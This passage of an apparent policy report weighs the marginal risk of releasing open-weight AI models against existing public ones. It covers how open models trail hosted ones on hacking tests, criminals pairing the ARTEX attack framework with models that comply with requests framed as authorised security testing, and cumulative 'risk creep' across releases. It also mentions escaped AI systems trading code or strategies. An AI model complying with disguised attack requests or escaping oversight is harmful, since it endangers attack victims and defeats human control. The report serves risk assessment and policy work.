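The developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss warns against using the models to diagnose or treat disease. In a test on 4,000 short factual questions without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% and the smaller version to 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini. Web access usually reduces such errors, but some people will run the models without it. Errors could still harm these users, even though other open-weight models also make mistakes.

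The argument is weakest for loss of control. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one good model, and a second equivalent may be of no further use. An AI system that escapes human control does not depend on anyone choosing it over another, so each risky system is another chance for something to go wrong. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a single risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second could double that. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

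1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

With ten such models, the risk is 9.6%. The tenth adds 0.91 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The nine earlier models reduce the risk it adds by less than a tenth, whereas a single public substitute could remove nearly all the added risk of misuse.

The failures may not be independent. Two near-copies with the same training could share a flaw and go wrong in the same circumstances, and if one failure were already catastrophic, the second would add little. But people would run the two models with different tools, on different tasks and with different levels of supervision, so one might meet the triggering circumstances when the other did not. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped systems could make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code or strategies, in which case two would be more than twice as dangerous as one.

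These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate for any current model. The structure of the argument does not depend on them. To show that its model adds little risk of losing control, a developer has to show that the model itself is unlikely to fail, and pointing to a competitor's unreliable model does not help.

### What withholding a near-copy achieves

Defenders of open release can accept all of this and still think that withholding a model is not worthwhile when a close equivalent can already be downloaded, because holding it back may prevent very little harm. Williams and colleagues criticise the way companies apply this argument, but they find it reasonable to doubt that precautions are worth the time and money if they do not make anyone noticeably safer.

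Withholding the model also denies people its benefits. Researchers and companies can adapt an open-weight model, run it without sending data to anyone, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. OpenAI expects open models to matter especially for health care in poorer countries, where cost and privacy can rule out hosted services. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b almost matched o3. An open release may also contribute to safety. OpenAI chose not to train the written reasoning that gpt-oss produces before it answers, so that researchers could study whether reading it helps to catch misbehaviour.

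But defenders of release have to discount its benefits as well as its harms. If attackers could use Kimi K2 instead of gpt-oss, so could a clinic. A perfect copy of an existing model adds no harm and no benefit, so users lose nothing if the developer withholds it. Defenders also can't count convenience only as a benefit, because a version that runs on a single machine is more useful to an attacker with one computer as well as to a clinic with one.

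The defence is more convincing when something keeps legitimate users, but not attackers, from using the models already public. A hospital's lawyers may forbid a model with an unclear licence, and a government department may refuse to use one from a foreign developer. Neither restriction stops attackers. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it commercially, so the release could give cautious organisations access they had lacked while giving attackers little they did not already have. The argument is somewhat weaker for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released under limited commercial terms.

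Legitimate users far outnumber attackers, so a small improvement for each user can add up to a large benefit. That may justify releasing a near-copy of a public model when the risk is phishing or spam, where each extra attack does limited damage. The case is much harder to make for pandemic pathogens, because one extra successful attack could outweigh years of benefits to everyone else. A developer who justifies a release there by pointing to an existing model needs good evidence that the existing model can do everything the new one can, including the practical troubleshooting on which gpt-oss was ahead.

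## How the baseline moves as models spread

The public models that developers cite as substitutes keep getting better. While OpenAI was still assessing gpt-oss, two new public models closed most of its lead. If the baseline is the most useful model an attacker can get, any open-weight release can raise it. Nobody can recall released weights, so releasing a safer model later does not lower the baseline.

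Hosted models add less to the baseline as long as their safeguards hold. In the earlier example, attackers did better with an open-weight model than with the rival's more capable hosted one, because the hosted model's safeguards held. A developer can therefore build a much more dangerous hosted model without moving the baseline. The baseline jumps when someone gets past the safeguards, steals the weights or publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. The best hosted models give a rough idea of where the baseline is heading, and researchers have tried to measure how long it takes to catch up.

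### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first hosted model that scored as high as an open-weight model on a test, then taking the time between the two release dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* uses Epoch's index for hacking ability alone.

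Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 short hacking tasks and has them attack simulated company networks from start to finish, as described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests general ability as well as hacking. Its findings on two Chinese models appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

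| Measured by | Published | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | Average of the leading models | About 3 months |
| NIST | May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
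| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's broad measure and five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. Developers' own claims can be more flattering. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test.

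It is also hard to tell whether open models are catching up. AISI's range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the long end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests. AISI puts less weight on the long simulated attacks because it has only a few and can't tell from the results whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get their best possible performance.

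Open-weight models can lag hosted models by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a hosted model released only 3.4 months earlier, while the best hosted model at the time scored 60. The difference is greater on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. Forkast (2026) reports scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for the newer open-weight model Kimi K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

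Hosted models have also improved in jumps. AISI warns that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the advances that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same performance.

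In other tests, open models came much closer. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report of a WIRED story, the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. In the harder scenario, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27.

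### What a four-month lead adds

An assessor can combine the size of a model's lead with the time others take to catch up. Suppose a developer publishes a model that gives attackers a 3.3% success rate, when the best existing open-weight model gives 3.0%. If the developer held it back, other developers' open models would close the 0.3-percentage-point gap at a steady rate over four months. Suppose also that attackers make 100 attempts a month and always use the best open model.

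The release adds 0.3 points on the first day and nothing after four months, so on average it adds 0.15 points over 400 attempts:

added successes = 100 × 4 × 0.003 / 2 = 0.6

If no other developer caught up, the release would add 0.3 successes a month, or 3.6 in the first year. If the others took seven months to catch up, as GLM-5.2 almost did on AISI's long attacks, it would add about 1.05. Open models tend to improve in steps because developers publish them one at a time. If nothing appeared for four months and then an equal model came out, the release would add 1.2 successes, twice the original estimate. The size of the lead matters just as much, since a release 3 points ahead would add 6 successes over the same four months.

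These estimates treat other developers' progress as independent of the release, but a release can speed up that progress. Anyone can train published weights further instead of building a model from scratch. A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, which works on hosted models too. And a company may bring its own release forward if a rival publishes a better model.

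Suppose the release makes every later open model arrive one month sooner, and those models would otherwise have kept improving at the same pace of 0.075 points a month. The release then adds about 1.2 successes in its first year instead of 0.6. It also adds 0.9 in every later year, because attackers are always using models a month ahead of those they would otherwise have had. An assessor who stops counting when other models catch up with the released one misses this later harm. The speed-up is hard to estimate, since nobody can observe when the later models would have appeared without the release.

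Distillation also means that a hosted model can raise the baseline even if no attacker gets past its safeguards. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind the American models at writing attacks. A model trained on another's answers would presumably learn little about subjects the other refuses to discuss. Refusals may therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities, as well as stopping individual users.

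### Models that attackers can run

Attackers cannot always run the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or about 18 of the processors that can each run the larger gpt-oss model. An assessor who includes Kimi K3 when setting the baseline for an amateur with a home computer probably sets the baseline too high.

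Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models of any kind within a year. For people who depend on such hardware, the baseline may rise well after the most capable open models improve. If a new release runs on a home computer and similar models take a year to close the 0.3-point gap, the release adds 1.8 successes, three times the original estimate.

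Most attackers don't need their own hardware, though, because cloud companies rent out access to open-weight models. Developers also publish smaller versions. Z.ai released a "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The blogger jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night, and that it needs very little human help to carry out attacks. This is one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, hardware will not hold back many attackers for long.

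The attention a model receives is a poor guide to how much people use it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, despite the attention it received in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that companies pay for. An assessor who relied on press coverage would have set the baseline too high in early 2025.

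### What attackers use

The best evidence of what attackers choose comes from a November 2026 FBI notice about ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and automates much of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals had been using it since at least August. They stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and gained access to more than 2,250 customer systems by compromising a backup service. Some attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target.

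ARTEX has no model of its own, so attackers must choose one, and they can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The FBI found that they mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these were capable enough, cheap, and complied with requests presented as authorised security testing. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to build an attack when the request was presented as a technical task.

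For a criminal who wants to try hundreds of targets, the baseline depends on a model's price and refusals as well as its ability. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A cheap model that never refuses may be more useful to this criminal than a better model that costs 70 times as much.

The evidence is weaker on open weights specifically, because the FBI's category is Chinese models, and attackers can use DeepSeek through the company's own service as well as by downloading it. Some also use hosted models at other people's expense. In October and November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded a group that stole customers' keys to AI models and used them for further thefts, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

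The counts of victims don't measure marginal risk either, because nobody knows how many of these break-ins would have happened with older tools. Even so, the evidence has changed a good deal since Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in a 2024 paper that they knew of no case of criminals using an open model to automate the search for flaws.

ARTEX, a tool released in the summer of 2026, also raised the baseline without any new model by making existing models more useful to attackers. Its author removed it from GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. An assessment of an open-weight model's risk can therefore go out of date when someone writes better software for using it.

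### What brings the baseline down

Attackers' success also depends on how secure their targets are, which defenders can improve. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws that it fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 more flaws. An attacker who later gets an equally capable open-weight model will not find those flaws in an updated browser. AISI describes the lag between hosted and open models as preparation time for this kind of work.

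However, a published fix can briefly help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, and it did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws faster therefore also need to get fixes to users sooner.

Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights gave defenders only a two-week head start, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That may be enough time to find some serious flaws, but hardly enough for thousands of organisations to install the fixes.

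Defences can shrink or enlarge the marginal risk of a release, depending on which attacks they stop. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. If these checks stopped half of otherwise successful biological attacks, whichever model the attacker used, the success rate would fall from 3.3% to 1.65% with the new model and from 3.0% to 1.5% without it. The release would then add 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.3. In software, defenders might use the best existing open-weight model to find and fix flaws, lowering the baseline from 3.0% to 2.0%. If the new model could find some flaws the old one missed, the success rate with it might fall only from 3.3% to 2.7%. The release would then add 0.7 points, although attackers would succeed less often than before.

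Faster detection also lowers the baseline, because defenders can interrupt an attack before it does much damage. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign in which the FBI urges companies to report attacks early so that it can warn others. The campaign started too recently for anyone to know whether it works.

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model or cancel stolen keys, but this helps only if the hosted model gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. If attackers succeed 3.4% of the time with the hosted model and 3.0% with the best open model, withdrawing the hosted model lowers their success rate only to 3.0%.

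Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which distributes models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. He is probably right about hospitals, but Delangue's argument is stronger for a browser, whose maker can update every copy.

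### Whether to accept a higher baseline

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to take the models that are already public as given. Kimi K3 will remain available whatever the developer does, so a forecast that left it out would exaggerate how much withholding the new model could reduce risk.

A forecast that other open models will catch up is different because it predicts other people's decisions. In the example, the release would add 3.6 successes in its first year if other open models did not improve, but only 0.6 if they caught up in four months. The difference of 3.0 depends on weights that nobody has published yet, and the companies that hold them can still delay or cancel their releases. The developer may still have good reason to expect those releases, given how steadily open models have followed hosted ones.

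Critics of post-AI baselines reply that developers raised the baseline themselves by approving earlier releases with the same test. This is only partly true, since some of the increase came from developers that published no comparison with existing models, and some came from software such as ARTEX. The criticism is fairest when a developer's own earlier model sets the baseline, because that developer could have prevented the increase it now takes as given.

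The critics are also right about the choice of a rule. A company or regulator that adopts a test for all future releases helps decide which models will be public in two years, so it cannot treat the future baseline as given. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers of open-weight models have to do much of this preparation before release, because afterwards they can only help strengthen defences.

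## How small steps add up over a series of releases

Suppose attempts at a harmful task succeed 2% of the time with the best public model, and each new open-weight release raises that rate by a fifth. All developers follow the rule that a release may raise the rate by at most a quarter over the best public model's rate. The first release raises the rate to 2.4% and passes. It is now the best public model, so the next developer compares its release with 2.4%, and that release passes too.

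| Release | Success rate | Points added | Multiple of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.40% | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 3rd | 3.46% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 4th | 4.15% | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 8th | 8.60% | 1.43 | 4.3 |
| 12th | 17.83% | 2.97 | 8.9 |

After twelve releases, attackers succeed 17.8% of the time, even though every developer stayed below the rule's limit. If each release had raised the rate by the full 25%, it would have reached 29.1%.

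Now suppose the rule is that no release may raise the rate above 4%, double its starting value. The third release passes at 3.46%. The fourth would raise the rate to 4.15%, so it fails, even though its percentage increase is no larger than those of the first three.

If each release raises the rate by a proportion g, the rate after n releases is:

rₙ = r₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

A percentage limit therefore allows larger and larger steps. With 1,000 attempts a year, the first release adds 4 successes a year and the twelfth adds 30, although both are 20% improvements. This is another reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. A limit of 0.5 points would have stopped the third release, but a limit in points only slows the growth, since twelve releases that each added 0.5 points would still raise the rate from 2% to 8%.

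*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the risk from AI as a whole. Growth in the example is exponential because the allowance is a percentage. If the allowance were in points, growth would be linear unless releases kept becoming more frequent. The paper predicts more models every year as investment grows. It says that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but recommends that developers make other comparisons as well. It calls a rule that compares each open-weight release only with the last one a "slippery slope".

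Real releases may not follow this curve. If a shortage of advice stops only some attackers and the rest lack practical skill, each improvement in advice will eventually add less risk. Growth can also be harmless when the starting risk is tiny. If one attempt in a million succeeded at first, about nine in a million would succeed after twelve releases. Whether preventing that increase would have justified stopping the fourth release depends on how much damage one success does.

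Experiments would rarely detect the increase as it happened. By the approximation that gives 430 people per group for a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 21,000 people per group to detect the first release's rise from 2% to 2.4%, and about 2,400 to detect the twelfth release's rise, the largest in the series. Detecting the whole rise from 2% to 17.8% would take only about 52 people per group. If a developer ran a trial the size of the Cambridge one before each release and gave the control group the previous best model, it would almost always find no significant difference. If it gave the control group the model from the start of the series, it would probably find the increase by the twelfth release.

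### Smaller steps and more developers

A limit on each release does not restrict how often developers may publish. Suppose a developer has built a model that would take the rate from 2% to 2.88%. That is 44% above the rate for the best public model, so the release fails. If the developer first publishes a weaker version that gives 2.4%, both versions pass, because each raises the rate by only 20%.

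This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to publish frequent updates. A company that publishes monthly takes smaller steps than one that publishes yearly, even if both improve at the same pace. If developers split each of the twelve releases in two, they would publish 24 models, each about 9.5% better than the last, and the rate would still end at 17.8%. Tightening the limit from 25% to 10% would not stop any of these releases.

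Some procedures are less likely to miss risk that builds up over several releases. Under its policy, Anthropic compares a new model with the models whose risks it has already analysed, so several small improvements can together be significant enough to require a new analysis. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or method of release, rather than rely on the previous assessment. This helps if the developer considers all the changes since the last full assessment together, but a developer that considers each change separately may find none of them material.

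The rate can climb in a similar way when several developers release models. If twelve companies each published one of the twelve models, each could truthfully report that it had raised the rate by a fifth. A limit on each company's own contribution would not help, because none of them would have come close to doubling the rate. The rate also rises faster when more companies release models. One developer that publishes two such models a year raises the rate by 44% a year. If five developers do the same, and each new model improves on the best public model at the time, the rate rises more than sixfold in a year.

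That calculation assumes that the releases come one after another. If five developers publish equally good models in the same week, attackers gain one step, plus whatever they get from combining the models. Extra developers therefore add to misuse risk mainly by shortening the time between improvements. But the risk of loss of control grows with each system, even when all five appear on the same day.

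### "Boiling frog" and "risk creep"

Critics of the marginal-risk test attribute this build-up to different causes. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga blame the baseline. If developers compare each model with the most dangerous ones already available, each "may appear incrementally safe" while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The twelve releases are an example.

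Williams and colleagues compare the gradual weakening of safeguards to water that heats too slowly for a frog to notice. If several companies each weaken their safeguards slightly, and each reasonably judges that its own contribution is small, the total risk can rise without any model becoming more capable. Suppose the least careful hosted service lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and each of six companies in turn decides that it can safely let through a fifth more than the least careful service so far. The sixth company would let through 14.9%.

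Williams and colleagues think this is plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. They add that measurement errors make it more likely. In the example of the twelve releases, suppose each developer measures a 20% increase when the true figure is 30%. Every release still passes the 25% rule, but the rate ends at 46.6%, compared with the 17.8% calculated from the reported increases.

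The Frontier Model Forum, whose members apply the test themselves, uses the term "risk creep" for a series of models that each add too little risk to cross a "net new" threshold, but whose increases compound until the risk has grown significantly. A model crosses such a threshold only if it makes possible something that was not possible before. If an attack costs $1 million and each of twelve releases cuts the cost by a fifth, the attack ends up costing about $69,000. Many people who could never have found a million dollars can then afford it, but no single release made the attack possible, because someone with a little more money could already have carried it out before that release.

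*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* borrows the "boiling frog" comparison from Chen and Alaga and stresses that risk may rise undetected. It contrasts this with the aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker has to meet that limit however unsafe other aircraft are, so one bad design does not relax the standard for the next.

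Some current guidance could allow a similar drift. Tse and colleagues advise developers to base their scrutiny of an open-weight model on how it compares with the best hosted models. A model that exceeds them warrants the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and users. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort at any given moment. But hosted models keep improving, so a model that would have needed an outside audit in one year might need only the simplified evaluation two years later, even if its dangerous abilities were the same. Tse and colleagues caution that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause afterwards.

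### The harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the same pattern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any one turn makes, but the thousand turns together take him from mild pain to agony. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each could claim to have harmed nobody.

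Parfit thought that the torturers were still acting wrongly. He rejected the assumption that, when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that one act matter. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In a simpler case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. If we judge each shot separately, neither made a difference, and we would have to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

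Shelly Kagan (2011) defended judging acts one at a time in *Do I Make a Difference?* If a torture victim is in mild pain at the start and in agony at the end, he will describe his pain differently at the two points. Kagan argued that his answer must therefore change from one turn to the next at some point, so some turn does make a difference. A torturer who doesn't know which turn it is should take into account the chance that it is his. Kagan gave the example of a shop that orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average each purchase leads the shop to order one more chicken.

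Julia Nefsky (2011) replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* that a change in the victim's answer does not prove that any single turn hurt more. Words such as "painful" have no sharp boundary. Someone moving through a series of indistinguishable states has to start answering differently somewhere, but that state need not feel worse than the one before. She also doubted that the averages always work out as Kagan's do, even where real thresholds exist, because the customer's expected effect depends on how likely sales are to be close to the next multiple of 25.

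Most of this dispute does not arise for the twelve releases, because each one changes the success rate by a definite amount. The first adds 0.4 points, even though no affordable trial could detect it, and the twelve additions sum to the whole rise of 15.8 points. Someone who judges acts one at a time, as Kagan does, can therefore still criticise the 25% rule. With 1,000 attempts a year, the rule lets a developer treat 4 extra successful attacks a year as none. Parfit listed ignoring very small effects on large numbers of people as a separate mistake.

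Parfit's two gunmen, who shoot the same victim at once when either shot alone would kill, are a better comparison for developers who are about to publish similar models. If either developer holds back, the other's model is still available, and attackers do about as well as they would have with both. So each developer can measure the effect of its own release perfectly and still find that it adds almost no risk.

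### One developer holds back, or all of them do

Critics who blame the releases for the whole increase assume that it would not have happened without them. To examine this assumption, suppose that four developers take turns publishing the twelve models, one every three months for three years. Attackers make 250 attempts a quarter and always use the best public model. Suppose at first that each developer improves its models on its own schedule, regardless of what the others do.

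| Who withholds their models | Successes in three years | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 237 | 0 |
| The first developer only | 230 | 7 |
| The first developer only, if the others build on its weights | 153 | 84 |
| All four, if an outsider publishes the same models a year later | 119 | 118 |
| All four, if nobody else publishes | 60 | 177 |

If only the first developer withholds its three models, attackers wait three months each time for the next developer's model, so the effect is small. Developers later in the rotation can prevent more, but even the fourth prevents only 13 successes. The four separate effects sum to about 40, so more than three quarters of the successes that the developers could prevent together are not counted in any developer's marginal risk.

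In Kagan's shop example, the expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect of all of them. Here the two differ. The average is 44 successes per developer, but a developer that holds back alone prevents between 7 and 13. A developer that reports an effect of 7 and a critic who says that the four developers together added 177 are both correct, because the first figure measures one developer's decision and the second measures the combined effect of all four.

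Both figures depend on forecasts. The figure of 7 holds only if the other three developers keep to their schedules. If each developer instead starts from the best public weights and improves them by a fifth, three missing models mean three missing steps. The rate then ends at 10.3%, and the first developer prevents 84 successes by itself. *EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the habit of declaring a particular future inevitable and measuring the "margin" from there. It calls this speculation, which is legitimate as long as nobody mistakes it for fact. The post is about effective altruists' reasoning in general, but its criticism also applies to a developer that presents 7 as a measurement when most of the difference between 7 and 84 comes from a guess about its competitors.

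The critic's figure of 177 is just as conditional, because it assumes that nobody outside the four would publish anything. If an outsider published the same models a year later, restraint by all four would prevent only 118. If the outsider relied on the four's weights or trained on their models' answers, their restraint would delay it for longer and so prevent more. If the outsider were as advanced as the four, their restraint would prevent almost nothing unless the outsider also held back.

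Parfit held that the group that together harms people is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If a series of open-weight releases increases risk, that group could be every organisation able to publish a competitive model, including companies in several countries with no shared regulator, and its members may never have met or agreed on anything.

Accumulation is thus a much stronger objection to an industry-wide rule than to a single company's decision. An industry that adopts the 25% rule can expect the whole series of releases, and the alternative is a different rule for everyone. A company deciding whether to publish one model can still cite that model's small marginal risk, provided it has good evidence for its forecast.

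### The record from 2023 to 2026

Public models have become more capable, most clearly at hacking, where GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox. Today's open-weight models let an attacker do much more than those of 2023.

That is good evidence that the baseline has risen, but much weaker evidence that it rose through a series of releases that each passed a marginal-risk test, as the critics describe. To show that, researchers would need published comparisons of each release in a series with the one before, preferably on the same tests. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss is the most detailed comparison of this kind, but it covers only one step. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open includes no such comparison. Much of the increase may have come from developers that never applied the test, and a better rule would not have stopped them unless they had followed it.

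It is also unclear whether the steps were small. Hosted models made sudden advances in hacking in April 2026. If an open model made a similar jump, a limit of 25% per release would block its release, provided the developer applied the limit. The gradual build-up that critics describe is a danger only to the extent that progress comes in steps small enough to pass the limit.

The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. RAND's study, the Cambridge laboratory trial and the computer-based trial with novices all used control groups without AI, so in principle each measured everything that models had added up to that point. But they used different tasks, participants and scoring, so their results do not form a trend. Comparing a score for a written plan in 2023 with a success rate in a laboratory in 2025 does not show how much the danger grew in between.

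*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the lack of a shared baseline as one difficulty of relying on marginal risk. If one company reports an increase of 0.3 points over the best open-weight model and another reports 2.3 points over search engines, nobody can add the two figures to find how much total risk has changed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead estimates the risk from AI as a whole. It covers scenarios such as phishing, data theft, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it stops working) and ransomware attacks on small companies. For each scenario, the researchers first estimate the risk assuming attackers make no significant use of AI. They use a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which the estimate for one stage of an attack feeds into the next. They then change the estimates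 to represent a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The added risk is the difference between the two results.

If researchers repeated such an estimate every year against the same baseline, they could see a build-up that comparisons between successive releases would miss. The results would still be estimates rather than counts of attacks. They would also measure the combined effect of all the models, so researchers would need further analysis to tell which releases had caused the increase.

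Counts of real victims do not settle the question either. A rise in successful attacks since 2023 could come from small increases in risk adding up, but also from more attackers, cheaper hacking software or worse security. Even if attacks fell, better defences could be hiding the accumulated risk.

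## Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

Some developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. They measure marginal risk against the rival's model, arguing that if attackers can already get dangerous help from it, strict safeguards on another model may prevent little harm. Of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that compared their models with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so mainly when defining which models count as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described when they might relax their protections.

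### How the clauses changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

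The clause that replaced this in October 2024 was much broader. It no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate.

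OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about lowering safeguards because a competitor had. The second, from April 2025, has one in a section headed "Marginal risk". OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model at its High threshold, or at the more severe Critical one, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

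Google DeepMind moved in the other direction, at least in its wording. In February 2025 it added a clause saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and in September 2025 it removed that clause. It kept a narrower one that lets it lower the recommended security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. It also still holds that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

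In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropping the clause and its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy had reserved for more capable models, became a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start with high safeguards that it might lower if rivals did not match them, and now starts with lower ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

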